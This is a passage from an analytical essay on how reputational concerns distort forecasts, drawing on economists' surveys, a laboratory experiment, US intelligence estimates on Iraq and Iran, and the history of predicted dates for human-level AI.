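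Marinovic and colleagues found that these anonymous forecasts were more dispersed than those in the *Business Week* survey, which printed forecasters' names. This fits the idea that named forecasters stay close to the consensus. But the same researchers had found that the named forecasters exaggerated, in which case anonymity should have narrowed the spread. They suggest that the anonymous survey may contain even more exaggeration and say that the question needs more careful work. Carelessness among anonymous forecasters would also widen the spread. Some of the difference could come from the surveys having different respondents, since the researchers didn't match individuals across them.

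Forecasters may not answer honestly even when a survey is anonymous. People in the industry told the researchers that forecasters often seem to send the anonymous survey the same figure they have prepared for publication. They have no strong reason to produce a second number, and they may worry that the survey's editor would notice the difference and realise that their public forecasts are strategic. If many forecasters do this, a comparison of named and anonymous surveys will understate the effect of naming forecasters.

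In *Forecaster Misbehavior*, Broer and Kohlhas found that individuals in the Philadelphia survey overrespond to both private and public information about US growth and inflation. They consider two explanations, overconfidence and a wish to differ from other forecasters. Because the survey is anonymous, respondents have little reason to try to stand out unless they are copying their public forecasts. Overconfidence would affect anonymous forecasts too.

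Stock analysts offer a cleaner comparison. When Thomson Reuters switched to anonymous analyst research, some analysts became anonymous while others stayed named. In *Anonymous Forecasts*, Lin treats the switch as a natural experiment, in which an outside event, rather than a researcher, assigns people to groups. After the switch, the anonymous analysts issued less optimistic and more accurate earnings forecasts than the named ones. The effect was larger for analysts whom readers couldn't easily identify from other sources, which supports the view that anonymity caused the difference.

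This is good evidence that putting a name on a forecast can make it worse. But Lin attributes the improvement to weaker pressure from brokerage houses to please clients. Those analysts had been biased toward what clients wanted to hear, which is different from a bias toward the consensus or away from an old mistake. Anonymity could shift technology forecasts in either direction. An anonymous researcher at an AI company might give a later date because she no longer has to please investors, or an earlier one because she no longer fears ridicule.

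### Coloured balls and a paid audience

Survey data never contain the private signal, so researchers have to infer it. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) created the signal in a laboratory game with 94 participants. Each ball had a visible shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange, and came from one of two urns with equal probability. In the informative urn the shell always matched the core, while in the other the two colours were unrelated.

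One participant, the reporter, saw the ball's shell and sent a report. An evaluator then saw the report and the ball's core, and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter's pay rose with that estimate, so she earned more by appearing well informed. She had to report a blue shell truthfully, but she could report an orange shell as either orange or blue.

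The known share of blue cores represented the consensus. When 80% of cores were blue, a core with an orange shell still had a 57% chance of being blue, so a reporter who wanted to look well informed should have said "blue" even after seeing an orange shell. When only 60% were blue, that chance fell to 33%, and reporting orange was the better choice if the evaluator trusted the reporter.

Before each draw, reporters planned whether they would tell the truth about an orange shell. Once they had experience with the game, they chose the truthful plan 37% of the time when the consensus was strong and 49% of the time when it was mild. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but reporters often misreported even where honesty could have benefited them. About 41% of reporters hid orange shells most of the time under both conditions, 30% were mostly truthful under both, and only 15% switched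 between conditions as the theory predicts.

To find out why people misreported under the mild consensus, Meloso and colleagues ran sessions with computerised evaluators that always treated the report as truthful. The share of truthful plans rose by 17 percentage points, to about two thirds, under the mild consensus but did not change under the strong one. Part of the misreporting in the original game therefore seems to come from doubt about whether evaluators will trust an unusual report.

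The human evaluators did not allow enough for reporters hiding what they had seen. Under the strong consensus, after a "blue" report and an orange core, they put the chance that the urn was informative at 30% on average. Given how reporters actually behaved, it should have been 44%, because many of those reporters had seen an orange shell, which matched the core, but reported "blue" anyway.

The experiment suggests that people hide evidence more when their audience already leans strongly the other way. Someone with evidence that AI will arrive early would have most reason to keep quiet when nearly everyone thinks it is far off. But the players were rewarded only for looking well informed in the current round. They met a randomly chosen partner each time, so a reporter's past mistake, unlike Ana's, did not follow her to her next audience.

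### The cost of a large revision

A forecaster who has published before also has to consider her old forecast. Readers take a large revision as evidence that the old forecast was bad, and perhaps that she is a bad forecaster.

Prendergast and Stole also study a manager who makes the same kind of decision repeatedly while the truth stays fixed. An able manager starts with precise information, so she seldom has to change course much as evidence arrives, while a less able one starts with a noisy guess and has to change more. An audience that can't check the truth will therefore treat a large change of mind as a sign of low ability. Early in her career the manager exaggerates to show that she has information of her own, and later she changes too little because a change would discredit her earlier decisions. Ottaviani and Sørensen summarise this prediction as "impetuous youngsters and jaded old-timers".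 In their own account, the young are instead cautious because they don't yet know how good they are.

Prendergast and Stole's assumption that nobody sees the outcome is unrealistic for quarterly profits, but it fits a forecast of human-level AI quite well while the predicted date is decades away. Readers who can't yet check the forecast against the event can still compare it with the forecaster's previous one.

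A simple formula shows what such a forecaster publishes. Let h be her honest date and p the date she published last time. Suppose she wants to keep the square of her distance from h small, and also c times the square of her distance from p, where c measures how much she dislikes revising. Her best choice is

f = (h + cp)/(1 + c).

With c = 0 she publishes her honest date. With c = 1 she moves halfway.

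Suppose she has published 2035, and then an important method fails and her honest date jumps to 2045. For simplicity, assume it stays there, as it nearly would for the forecaster with a bell-shaped belief in the previous section. If she publishes once a year with c = 1, her dates are 2040, 2042.5, 2043.75 and about 2044.4. She is gradually reporting a single change of mind, but readers who see the date slip four years in a row may think that she is slowly losing confidence or adding a little more safety margin each time.

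Throughout those years, her published date is earlier than the one she believes. A reader who suspected her of excessive caution and subtracted a few years would make the error worse. If faster progress had instead moved the date she believed from 2045 to 2035, she would have published 2040, then 2037.5, and her dates would have been too late. Reluctance to revise therefore keeps forecast dates too late when AI progresses faster than people expected and too early when it progresses more slowly.

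Whether a forecaster revises gradually depends on how the penalty for revising grows with the size of the revision. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the revision, one big revision is worse than several small ones. If every revision carries the same penalty whatever its size, because it takes effort or draws unwelcome attention, she does better to leave the date alone until it is badly wrong and then move it all at once. A date that stays at 2035 for six years and then jumps to 2045 may therefore also come from someone who dislikes revising.

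### Evidence that economists revise too little

Under the averaging rule from the previous section, honest revisions should not be predictable from earlier ones. But World Economic Forum (2014) notes that when forecasts of growth and many other economic quantities are revised, the next revision tends to be in the same direction. Forecasters who were reluctant to move far from their old forecasts would produce this pattern.

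The evidence that German forecasters are reluctant to revise their predictions is modest. Müller and Kirchgässner (2006), in *Are forecasters reluctant to revise their predictions?*, reasoned that if forecasters lose something by admitting a mistake, their new forecasts should be biased toward their old ones. They found "some evidence" of this bias in 35 years of joint predictions by Germany's main economic research institutes, and calculated from it how reluctant the institutes must have been to revise. But several institutes have to agree on each joint prediction, and a group that has negotiated a figure may be slow to change it for reasons unrelated to pride. Fritsche and Heilemann (2010), in *Too Many Cooks?*, studied the same forecasting process and found no strong evidence of bias or inefficiency in the institutes' forecasts.

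Deschamps and Ioannidis (2013), in *Can rational stubbornness explain forecast biases?*, used a design that better separates concern for reputation from slowness to take in news. Using professional growth forecasts for the G7 countries from 1989 to 2010, they compared situations in which a large revision reveals a lot about a forecaster's ability with situations in which it reveals little. This difference should not matter if forecasters revise too little only because they are slow to take in news. If they are protecting their reputations, they should hold back most where a large revision would most suggest low ability, and this is what Deschamps and Ioannidis found. Of these studies, theirs gives the best support for the idea that economists smooth their forecasts to look able.

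The main rival explanation is that news reaches forecasters slowly. The World Economic Forum describes a theory by Mankiw and Reis in which people update their information only from time to time, and cautions that it might not describe forecasters well. Slow information and reluctance both produce a string of small revisions in the same direction, but a reluctant forecaster is holding back some of the news she already has, while a slow one has published everything she has taken in. If forecasters hear the news at different times, the average of their forecasts can also move gradually in one direction even though each of them revises fully.

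Marinovic and colleagues think a study by Ehrbeck and Waldmann casts doubt on the reputational explanation. The study found that forecasters who made larger revisions also made larger errors, so anyone who wanted to look able had a reason to make small revisions. But it also found that revisions and errors tended to be in the same direction, which suggests that forecasters were revising too much.

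Halperin and Mazlish examined average survey expectations from 89 countries and found stronger overreaction at long horizons than at short ones. Aktug and Rezghi (2025) report that forecasts in the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* also overreact to news, especially over longer horizons, although the response to bad news is more measured. A long horizon in these studies is a few years, so neither result transfers directly to forecasts of a date in the 2040s. But these findings make it risky to assume that people who forecast distant events revise too little because some people who forecast next year's growth do.

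Until 2025 passed, Ana could protect her record by standing by her forecast or moving it a little at a time. After that, she had to name a new year. If she mainly wanted to admit as little error as possible, she should have chosen the earliest year she could defend, perhaps 2028, and described the original forecast as nearly right. A much later year, such as 2046, would have admitted a larger error. Reluctance to revise therefore gives her a reason to name an early date after a miss. She will publish a later date than the one she believes only if her fear of a second miss outweighs that reluctance.

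## Why a public error might lead to a later date

If Ana predicts that the machines will arrive in 2028 and they don't, anyone can see her error when 2029 begins. If she predicts 2046, she can't be proved wrong before the end of that year unless the machines arrive sooner. A forecaster who has already seen one of her predicted dates pass may therefore worry more about naming a date that is too early than one that is too late. The reputational hypothesis depends on this kind of asymmetric loss, which, unlike the pull toward the consensus, could make a whole field's dates too late at once.

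### The price of being early

Suppose a forecaster pays a cost a for each year by which her date comes before the event, and a cost b for each year by which it comes after. (These letters have nothing to do with the gamma distribution used earlier.) She is thinking of naming a date one year later. If the event still hasn't happened by then, the change saves her a, and if it has already happened, the change costs her b. Let F be her honest probability that the event happens by the date she is considering. A later date is better as long as a(1 − F) is greater than bF, so she should stop at the date where

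F = a/(a + b).

If being early is as bad for the forecaster as being late, F is one half and she publishes her actual median. If being early is three times as bad, F is three quarters, so she publishes the year by which she thinks the event is 75% likely and presents it as her 50% date.

If a forecaster has a constant known hazard and an honest median 25 years ahead, her probability that the event is still to come is one half after 25 years and one quarter after 50. Her forecast horizon is therefore 25 years if the penalties for being early and late are equal, and 50 years if the penalty for being early is three times as large. In general, the horizon is 25 × log₂(1 + a/b) years, where a is the penalty for being early and b is the penalty for being late. A sevenfold penalty for being early makes it 75 years, and a threefold penalty for being late reduces it to about ten.

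The same penalty for being early delays a forecast more when the evidence is weaker and the forecaster's beliefs are less precise. With a threefold penalty, the forecaster with a bell-shaped belief and a 25-year median publishes a date about 32 years ahead, while the one who doesn't know the hazard rate publishes a date 75 years ahead. The same fear can therefore add seven years to one forecast and fifty to another.

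Giving a later date is not dishonest if the forecaster states the probability, as in "75% by year 50". But many people who make public predictions just name a year, so they can choose a cautious one without saying anything they believe to be false. If Ana privately expects the event in 2032 and assumes a constant hazard, she thinks it is about 69% likely by 2036. She would name 2036 if predicting too early were a little over twice as bad for her as predicting too late.

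A forecaster who has always feared being early will have published late dates from the start, and under a constant hazard her dates will slip no faster than honest ones. Fear of *repeating* an error adds to the slippage only if the miss makes being early worse for her, relative to being late, than it was before. Suppose a forecaster who assumes a constant hazard first publishes her honest date of year 25, and that year passes without the event. Her honest date is now year 50. If the miss has made a second early date three times as bad for her as a late one, she publishes year 75 instead. Her published date has then slipped by 50 years, 25 of which are distortion.

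A public miss could plausibly make a forecaster more afraid of another. An audience may excuse one failed date as bad luck but treat two as a habit, and journalists may watch the second date more closely because the first one failed. But a miss could also reduce that fear. Someone whose predictions have already become a joke has less reputation left to protect, and someone whose failed date nobody mentioned has learned that being wrong does little damage.

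A forecaster may prefer one kind of error because the other would do more harm, even when his reputation is not at stake. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe what they call the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence. An intelligence analyst who overestimated an enemy can argue that underestimating it would have been far more dangerous. If that was his reason when he wrote the estimate, he shaded it to protect his country rather than himself. A technology forecaster could also be acting unselfishly if he names a late date because he fears that a false alarm will waste public money.

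Economists have known for decades that forecasts become distorted when an error in one direction hurts the forecaster more than an error in the other. Marinovic and colleagues credit Granger (1969) and Zellner (1986) with pointing out that such forecasters do best to publish forecasts with predictable errors. Later researchers used those errors to estimate how much each kind of mistake hurts the forecaster. The direction of the bias depends on which mistake hurts more. After events have arrived sooner than experts predicted, their audience remembers that the dates were too late, so the safe choice is an earlier date.

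Forecasting too late a date may even earn an expert credit if most others forecast a later one. Tetlock and Mellers imagine an expert who thought in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years, but not within five. It broke up in 1991, and they ask whether we should call him wrong or praise him for coming so much closer than most experts did.

### What a missed forecast costs

The clearest evidence that bad forecasts can damage a career comes from stock analysts. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, the inexperienced were also more likely to lose their jobs for forecasts far from the consensus. Analysts who forecast badly may be bad at other parts of the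 job too, so the forecasts may not explain every dismissal. Still, these findings give inexperienced analysts good reason to fear a conspicuous error.

The result applies only partly to people who forecast technology. An employer can judge a stock analyst on many forecasts, while someone who predicts human-level AI may live to see only one or two of their dates pass. The experts whose missed AI dates attract attention are also mostly well established, and experience protected analysts from the consequences of error in Hong, Kubik and Solomon's data.

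These dismissals also don't show that forecasters are punished more for errors in one direction than the other. Hong and Kubik examined direction in *Analyzing the Analysts* and found that employers favoured optimists. Accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a high-status brokerage house, but among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus made better career moves. When analysts covered shares that their own firm had underwritten, their careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. The same shift happened across the industry during the stock market mania.

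Here, one kind of error hurts the forecaster more than the other because of what employers want to sell, not because of past mistakes. The optimistic forecast of a new technology is usually the early one. If technology companies reward their staff for optimism, as brokerage houses did, a researcher at a company that is raising money may be penalized more for predicting a late date than an early one, even after a previous prediction has failed.

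Political experts seem to have found an easier way to deal with failed predictions, which is to excuse them. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock found that experts often did this and changed their views little. One excuse was that they had been right but early. Tetlock and Mellers cite the book when they warn that people judged on outcomes may defend a failed forecast as fundamentally right and "just off on timing".

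This excuse complicates the claim that misses lead to later dates. If audiences accept it, a miss does the expert little harm, so a stays low. If the expert believes it, she thinks the event is merely overdue, so her next date should be close. But people who didn't mind being wrong would have little need for an excuse. Tetlock's experts apparently wanted to protect their reputations, and did so by defending their old forecasts, much as the economists in the previous section did by revising too little.

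Having to answer for a forecast doesn't reliably make people more cautious or more accurate. In some of the experiments that Tetlock and Mellers review, it improved people's probability estimates and made them pay more attention to evidence against their views. In others, it made them more defensive, more committed to a failing course of action or more averse to risk. Tetlock and Mellers also distinguish accountability's effect on what analysts say they think from its effect on how they think.

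An analyst who fears criticism might also stop giving dates. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argue in a companion article, *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, that agencies protect themselves from unfair blame by writing estimates that nobody can prove wrong. They invent an example in which China "might eventually fissure into regional fiefdoms", but only if its leaders manage their problems badly and world growth stalls for a long time. The estimate has no date, so the analyst can't be shown to have missed one. If the forecasters most afraid of a second miss write this way, collections of dated predictions won't include them. Those who still give dates are then likely to be the ones who fear a miss least, and researchers who study only dated forecasts will underestimate the effect of fear.

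### Blame for one error and the opposite error

Tetlock and Mellers's main argument in this article is about which way blame pushes an agency. They use signal detection theory, which separates a forecaster's skill at telling two situations apart from the amount of evidence the forecaster needs before raising an alarm. In their example, an analyst must decide whether a foreign regime is unstable. Unstable regimes tend to produce more warning signs than stable ones, but some stable regimes produce as many as some unstable ones. In those cases, the analyst can't avoid errors and can only choose whether to risk raising a false alarm or missing real instability.

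Suppose the strength of warning signs follows a bell curve among both stable and unstable regimes, with the same spread but an average one and a half standard deviations higher for the unstable ones. An analyst who sets the threshold halfway between the averages catches 77% of unstable regimes and raises a false alarm about 23% of stable ones. Moving the threshold changes these rates even if his ability to read the evidence stays the same. If critics attack him for missing a revolution and he lowers the threshold by half a standard deviation, he catches 89%, but his false alarms rise to 40%. If they then attack him for raising false alarms and he moves the threshold to half a standard deviation above the midpoint, false alarms fall to 11%, but he catches only 60% of unstable regimes.

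Tetlock and Mellers call this back-and-forth "accountability ping-pong". The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), which contains their earlier chapter, sums up the attitude it produces as "don't make the last mistake". In a forecast of when a country will have a nuclear weapon, a date that is too late is a missed threat and a date that is too early is a false alarm. This attitude would therefore lead agencies to name earlier dates after a missed threat and later dates after a false alarm.

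The evidence for this cycle is mostly indirect. Tetlock and Mellers draw curves to show how an agency might trade one error for the other, but say that all of them except the line for pure guessing are "purely speculative". They add that nobody knows how accurate the intelligence agencies are. They do cite research on why critics judge forecasters unfairly. For example, people who know how an event turned out exaggerate how predictable it was, and they judge decisions by their results. That research makes it plausible that critics blame agencies unfairly, but it doesn't measure whether agencies respond by moving their thresholds.

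Their historical example is two failures by American intelligence agencies within two years. Critics accused the agencies of failing to connect the dots before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then of connecting too many dots about Iraq's weapons. Estimates of nuclear programmes can be examined more closely, because official investigators published much of what the analysts wrote and when they wrote it.

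| US estimate | Public failure before it | Judgement about the weapons programme | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, November 1990 | – | No formal, coordinated programme detected | No weapon until the late 1990s |
| Iraq, October 2002 | Underestimate of Iraq, found in 1991 | Iraq has restarted it | Weapon probably by 2010, unlikely before 2007–2009 |
| Iran, May 2005 | Overestimate of Iraq | Iran is determined to develop weapons | Weapon unlikely before the early to mid 2010s |
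| Iran, November 2007 | Overestimate of Iraq | Iran halted it in 2003 | Enough uranium for a weapon probably in 2010–2015 |

### Iraq, from too late to too early

The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, reported in 2005 on how US agencies had misjudged Iraq. Its *Case Study* begins with a November 1990 estimate that Iraq would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, analysts discovered that Iraq had been working on several ways of enriching uranium and "had been much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected". Iraq never built the weapon, but a late forecast can still be publicly shown to be wrong if outsiders see how far the work has progressed.

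The commission calls this a "humbling discovery" and says it had a major influence on the agencies' assessments throughout the early 1990s and afterwards. It also reports that the National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, later observed that analysts became concerned in 2002 that "they may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991". This describes a fear of repeating an error, but the council made the observation in hindsight, and an agency that has just raised a false alarm has reason to describe its mistake as excessive vigilance.

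In October 2002 the agencies judged, with moderate confidence, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade unless it was stopped, though probably not before 2007 to 2009. The CIA's public paper that month, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, put the date in the last half of the decade, or within a year if Iraq obtained nuclear material from abroad. After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild the programme since 1991. Having earlier underestimated the programme, the agencies had now overestimated it, as Tetlock and Mellers would predict.

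The timing fits this explanation less well. If fear of another surprise had been enough to change their judgement, the agencies would probably have raised the alarm soon after 1991. But through the mid-1990s they continued to judge that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme. In 1999, after international inspectors had left, they still had no specific evidence of a restart, and in December 2000 they wrote that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps. Their judgement began to shift only in 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but they were almost certainly for rockets.

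The technical part of the forecast hardly changed either. In 1997 the agencies thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a weapon, but could not say whether it had started. In 2002 they still estimated five to seven years, but they had now decided that Iraq had started, and counting from that year gave a new date of 2007 to 2009. Fear may have more influence over a yes-or-no judgment like this than over an engineering estimate.

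Some of the shift was also honest learning, since even an analyst with no concern for reputation would have become more suspicious of Iraq after the Gulf War. Suppose analysts thought it equally likely that Iraq did or didn't have a secret programme, and believed they would detect an existing one 90% of the time. After finding nothing, they should have put the chance of a programme at 9%. If they learned from the surprise of 1991 that they would detect one only 30% of the time, they should have put the chance at 41% after finding nothing.

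But finding nothing should still have lowered the probability a little, and the commission found that analysts had stopped lowering it. They treated missing evidence as a sign of Iraq's skill at hiding things, and effectively demanded proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. CIA nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable source could have convinced them that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its programme. The lesson of 1991 couldn't justify going that far. The analysts may have feared another miss or sincerely placed too much confidence in that lesson, and their behaviour would have looked much the same in either case.

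The commission mainly blamed ordinary failures of analysis and collection. It traced the nuclear misjudgement chiefly to the aluminium tubes, which had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The State Department's intelligence bureau, which had suffered the same embarrassment in 1991, did not accept that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the agencies produced the 2002 estimate far faster than usual, and that it went far beyond the consensus of the previous five years.

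In one case, the reported judgement may have differed from the honest one. The Department of Energy thought the tubes were for rockets but still agreed that Iraq was restarting its programme, citing other evidence. According to the Arms Control Association, one of the department's analysts told the commission that it "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". That sounds as if the department was worried about how it would look. But the immediate pressure came from the approaching war and the prevailing opinion in Washington, and the analyst did not mention 1991.

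### Iran and the charge of overcorrection

US intelligence agencies' embarrassing error over Iraq was a false alarm. If agencies try to avoid repeating their last mistake, their estimates of Iran should then have become less alarming and their dates later. In May 2005 they judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. The declassified key judgements in the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007) open instead with the claim, also made with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003.

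*CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) quotes President George W. Bush wondering whether the intelligence community was "trying so hard to avoid repeating its mistake on Iraq" that it had underestimated Iran. Bush had no evidence for this and raised it as one possibility; another was that analysts wanted to influence policy. *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* (Phillips, 2008), a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, acknowledged that the cause of the agencies' reversal on Iran "is not known".

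Treverton's history instead attributes the finding that Iran had halted the programme to new intelligence and the review it prompted. The agencies had a nearly final draft in early June 2007, and according to Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, its judgements were essentially the same as those of 2005. But new intelligence had begun to arrive in the first half of that year. The council delayed the estimate while analysts checked whether the information was reliable, considered whether Iran had planted it, and used it to reassess the older evidence.

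Fingar was defending his own work, but if his account is right, fear of repeating the Iraq error did not change the estimate by itself. The agencies already knew about that error when they judged in May 2005 that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, and when they repeated the judgement in the draft of June 2007. The new intelligence came between that draft and the reversal. Fear may still have made analysts readier to believe good news about Iran, but outsiders can't test this because the intelligence remains secret.

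The Iraq failure did change how the agencies wrote the estimate. The National Intelligence Council describes new rules that required the heads of intelligence-collecting agencies to submit formal assessments of their sources' strengths, weaknesses and credibility. Each estimate also had to explain terms such as "we judge" and distinguish the likelihood of an event from the analysts' confidence in their evidence. Another new standard called for analysts to point out any change from earlier judgements, which is partly why the 2003 halt appeared in the opening sentence.

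Rules like these should make estimates more accurate, but they also give an agency a defense when an estimate fails, so it is hard to separate learning from self-protection. The rules didn't only make it harder to call Iran a threat, because a claim that Iran had stopped its weapons program also needed good sources. The agencies had high confidence in that claim, but in the same paragraph they warned that Iran was at a minimum keeping open the option of nuclear weapons.

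The heads of the agencies approved the estimate on the understanding that it would stay secret, and President Bush decided a few days later to release the key judgements. The agencies are therefore unlikely to have written it for the press. But Fingar had expected close scrutiny, and Congress, which had asked for the estimate, could compare it with the one from 2005.

Treverton reports that new information tended to confirm the reversal's main finding, and that senior intelligence officials repeated it many times through early 2012. Those officials came from the same agencies and had some interest in defending the estimate. But an estimate distorted by fear of a false alarm should have been more likely to understate the threat, and officials found no reason to withdraw this one in just over four years of further intelligence.

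The forecast dates moved very little. In 2005 the agencies thought an Iranian weapon unlikely before the early to middle part of the next decade. In 2007 they thought Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. The two forecasts describe slightly different events, since a country with enough uranium must still build the weapon. Fingar said the agencies had not changed their timeline for the uranium, which determined how fast the whole programme could advance. The State Department's bureau gave a later date than the others, 2013 at the earliest, citing foreseeable technical and management problems in Iran. The bureau had also refused to endorse the false warning about Iraq's nuclear programme, so it had no such error of its own to avoid repeating.

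## AI predictions after the failures of the 1960s

AI research seems to offer a clearer case than the intelligence agencies do. Several of its founders predicted in the 1950s and 1960s that machines would match people within a few decades. By the mid-1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was, and over the next two decades very few of them published a date for human-level AI. Researchers across the field seem to have become afraid to make such predictions after the early ones publicly failed.

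In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) checked this story against several histories of the field and the original text of many predictions. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but found that people commonly exaggerate some of the best-known predictions. His corrections matter here because experts can only fear repeating wrong predictions that were actually made.

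### Simon, Minsky and *Life* magazine

Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. None was, so his public prediction had clearly failed by 1967. His most quoted prediction is from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

Muehlhauser read that sentence in context and doubts that Simon meant HLMI. The passage is about how people and machines would divide up work, and Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve rough and changeable surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, or face-to-face service. But the context doesn't settle what he meant, because he was reasoning from comparative advantage, the economic principle that people should do whatever work they are *relatively* best at. People would therefore keep some jobs even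 if machines could do every job better.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, gave vaguer timelines. In 1961, when he was 33, he said machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" (he died in 2016). In 1967 he wrote that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. Neither prediction included a year, so it is hard to say when either failed.

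Minsky may never have made the short forecast that people remember. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* that Minsky expected a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also claimed that the robot he was describing could travel around the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get along a straight corridor. He misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

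If Minsky's denial is true, he had no failed 1978 prediction to regret. The episode suggests that he cared how people saw him as a forecaster. But he objected as soon as the article appeared, at least three years before anyone could have tested the prediction, so he wasn't reacting to a failed forecast.

### Good's change of date

I. J. Good moved his predicted date for AI from 1978 to around 1994, plus or minus ten years, between 1962 and 1970. In 1965, he thought it more likely than not that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be built before the end of the century.

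A forecaster who didn't know the hazard rate and used a = 1 would have made the same revision. In 1962 she would have given the event a one-in-three chance of happening by 1970. When it didn't happen, she would have postponed her predicted date by sixteen years on that evidence alone.

The ranges Good gave don't fit that belief, though. In 1970, a forecaster who held it would have put only a 22% chance on the years from 1984 to 2004, with 37% before them and 41% after. Good offered those years as his range, so he seems to have been much more confident. If his 1959 range, twenty years multiplied or divided by one and a half, was meant to hold two-thirds of the probability, and he was equally confident in 1962, then eight years without an intelligence explosion should have moved his date by only about four months.

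Most of the sixteen years therefore needs another explanation. Good may have learned that the problem was harder than he had thought, or he may have had a more demanding machine in mind by 1970. His own predicted date had not yet passed, but Simon's chess deadline had passed three years earlier, so Good could have learned from Simon's mistake or become afraid of making a similar one.

### Silence

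Muehlhauser writes that after about 1973, few experts seemed to discuss HLMI as a medium-term possibility. The collection of published predictions he used contains only three individual forecasts of HLMI from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three come from calculations of when computers would match the brain's estimated computing power.

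We would expect researchers who were afraid of being wrong again to avoid making predictions. The few who did give dates could at least point to a calculation if they turned out to be wrong. But researchers who had come to think that human-level AI was very far off would also have had little reason to write about when it would arrive.

The change was also smaller than it looks. The same collection has only five pre-1971 forecasts by the earliest AI scientists, so the count fell from five to three. Most early publications on AI gave no view on how soon human-level machines would arrive. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have been less motivated than optimists to put their views in writing. In a 1972 survey, 42% of the computer scientists who answered already thought such machines were more than fifty years away. The field was much larger by the 1980s, so three forecasts is still a low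 number, but Muehlhauser came across several others that the collection lacks and suspects there are many more.

Researchers in the 1980s were excited about expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. These programs had begun to make money, and one that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation about $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about these products rather than HLMI. If so, the optimists of that decade may have given few dates for HLMI because their promises were about expert systems.

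### Ranges too wide to fail

John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, comes closest in this history to being a forecaster who was wrong and then hedged. Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had started the project to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that it would take "five to 500 years". That range runs from 1982 to 2477, so the forecast was unlikely to be proved wrong in the lifetime of anyone who heard it.

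McCarthy's answer could still have been honest. A forecaster with an unknown hazard, a = 1 and a median wait of 50 years gives the event a 9% chance of coming within five years and a 9% chance of taking more than 500, so "five to 500 years" is a fair summary of what she believes. McCarthy's reason for the range also makes sense. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala distinguish problems that need a lot of hard work from problems that need a new idea. People can often estimate how long hard work will take, but mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a famous problem because they know how hard it is to foresee an insight.

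Forecasters also gave very wide ranges before the field had any failures. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider discussed an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military thinking on their own before 1980. He reckoned this left about fifteen years in which people and computers would do their best thinking together, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

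Minsky said in an interview published in 1997 that around 1970 he had agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this view is from 1981, and the earliest for McCarthy is from 1977. Minsky may have remembered correctly, or he may have attributed to himself in 1970 a caution he learned later, which would have been an easy way to protect his record.

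### The 1984 panel

By 1984 some senior researchers were openly warning their colleagues not to claim too much. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel held at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened it by describing a worst case five years ahead, in which the big American and Japanese government programmes failed, the start-up companies went under, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects because they couldn't get money for anything connected with AI. Some people were calling this the "AI Winter". McDermott didn't think it was very likely, but he wanted to prevent it "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public". He asked the panel, among other things, what each researcher should do to ensure his own survival.

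Roger Schank of Yale worried about large companies, many of which had set up AI groups with people who had little training in the subject. He expected the groups to produce less than their employers hoped, and the companies' presidents to complain to senior officials at the Department of Defense, which paid for much of the research.

Schank also recalled that his colleague Eugene Charniak had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." He added that he might not manage those things in fifty years, because he kept discovering new reasons they were hard.

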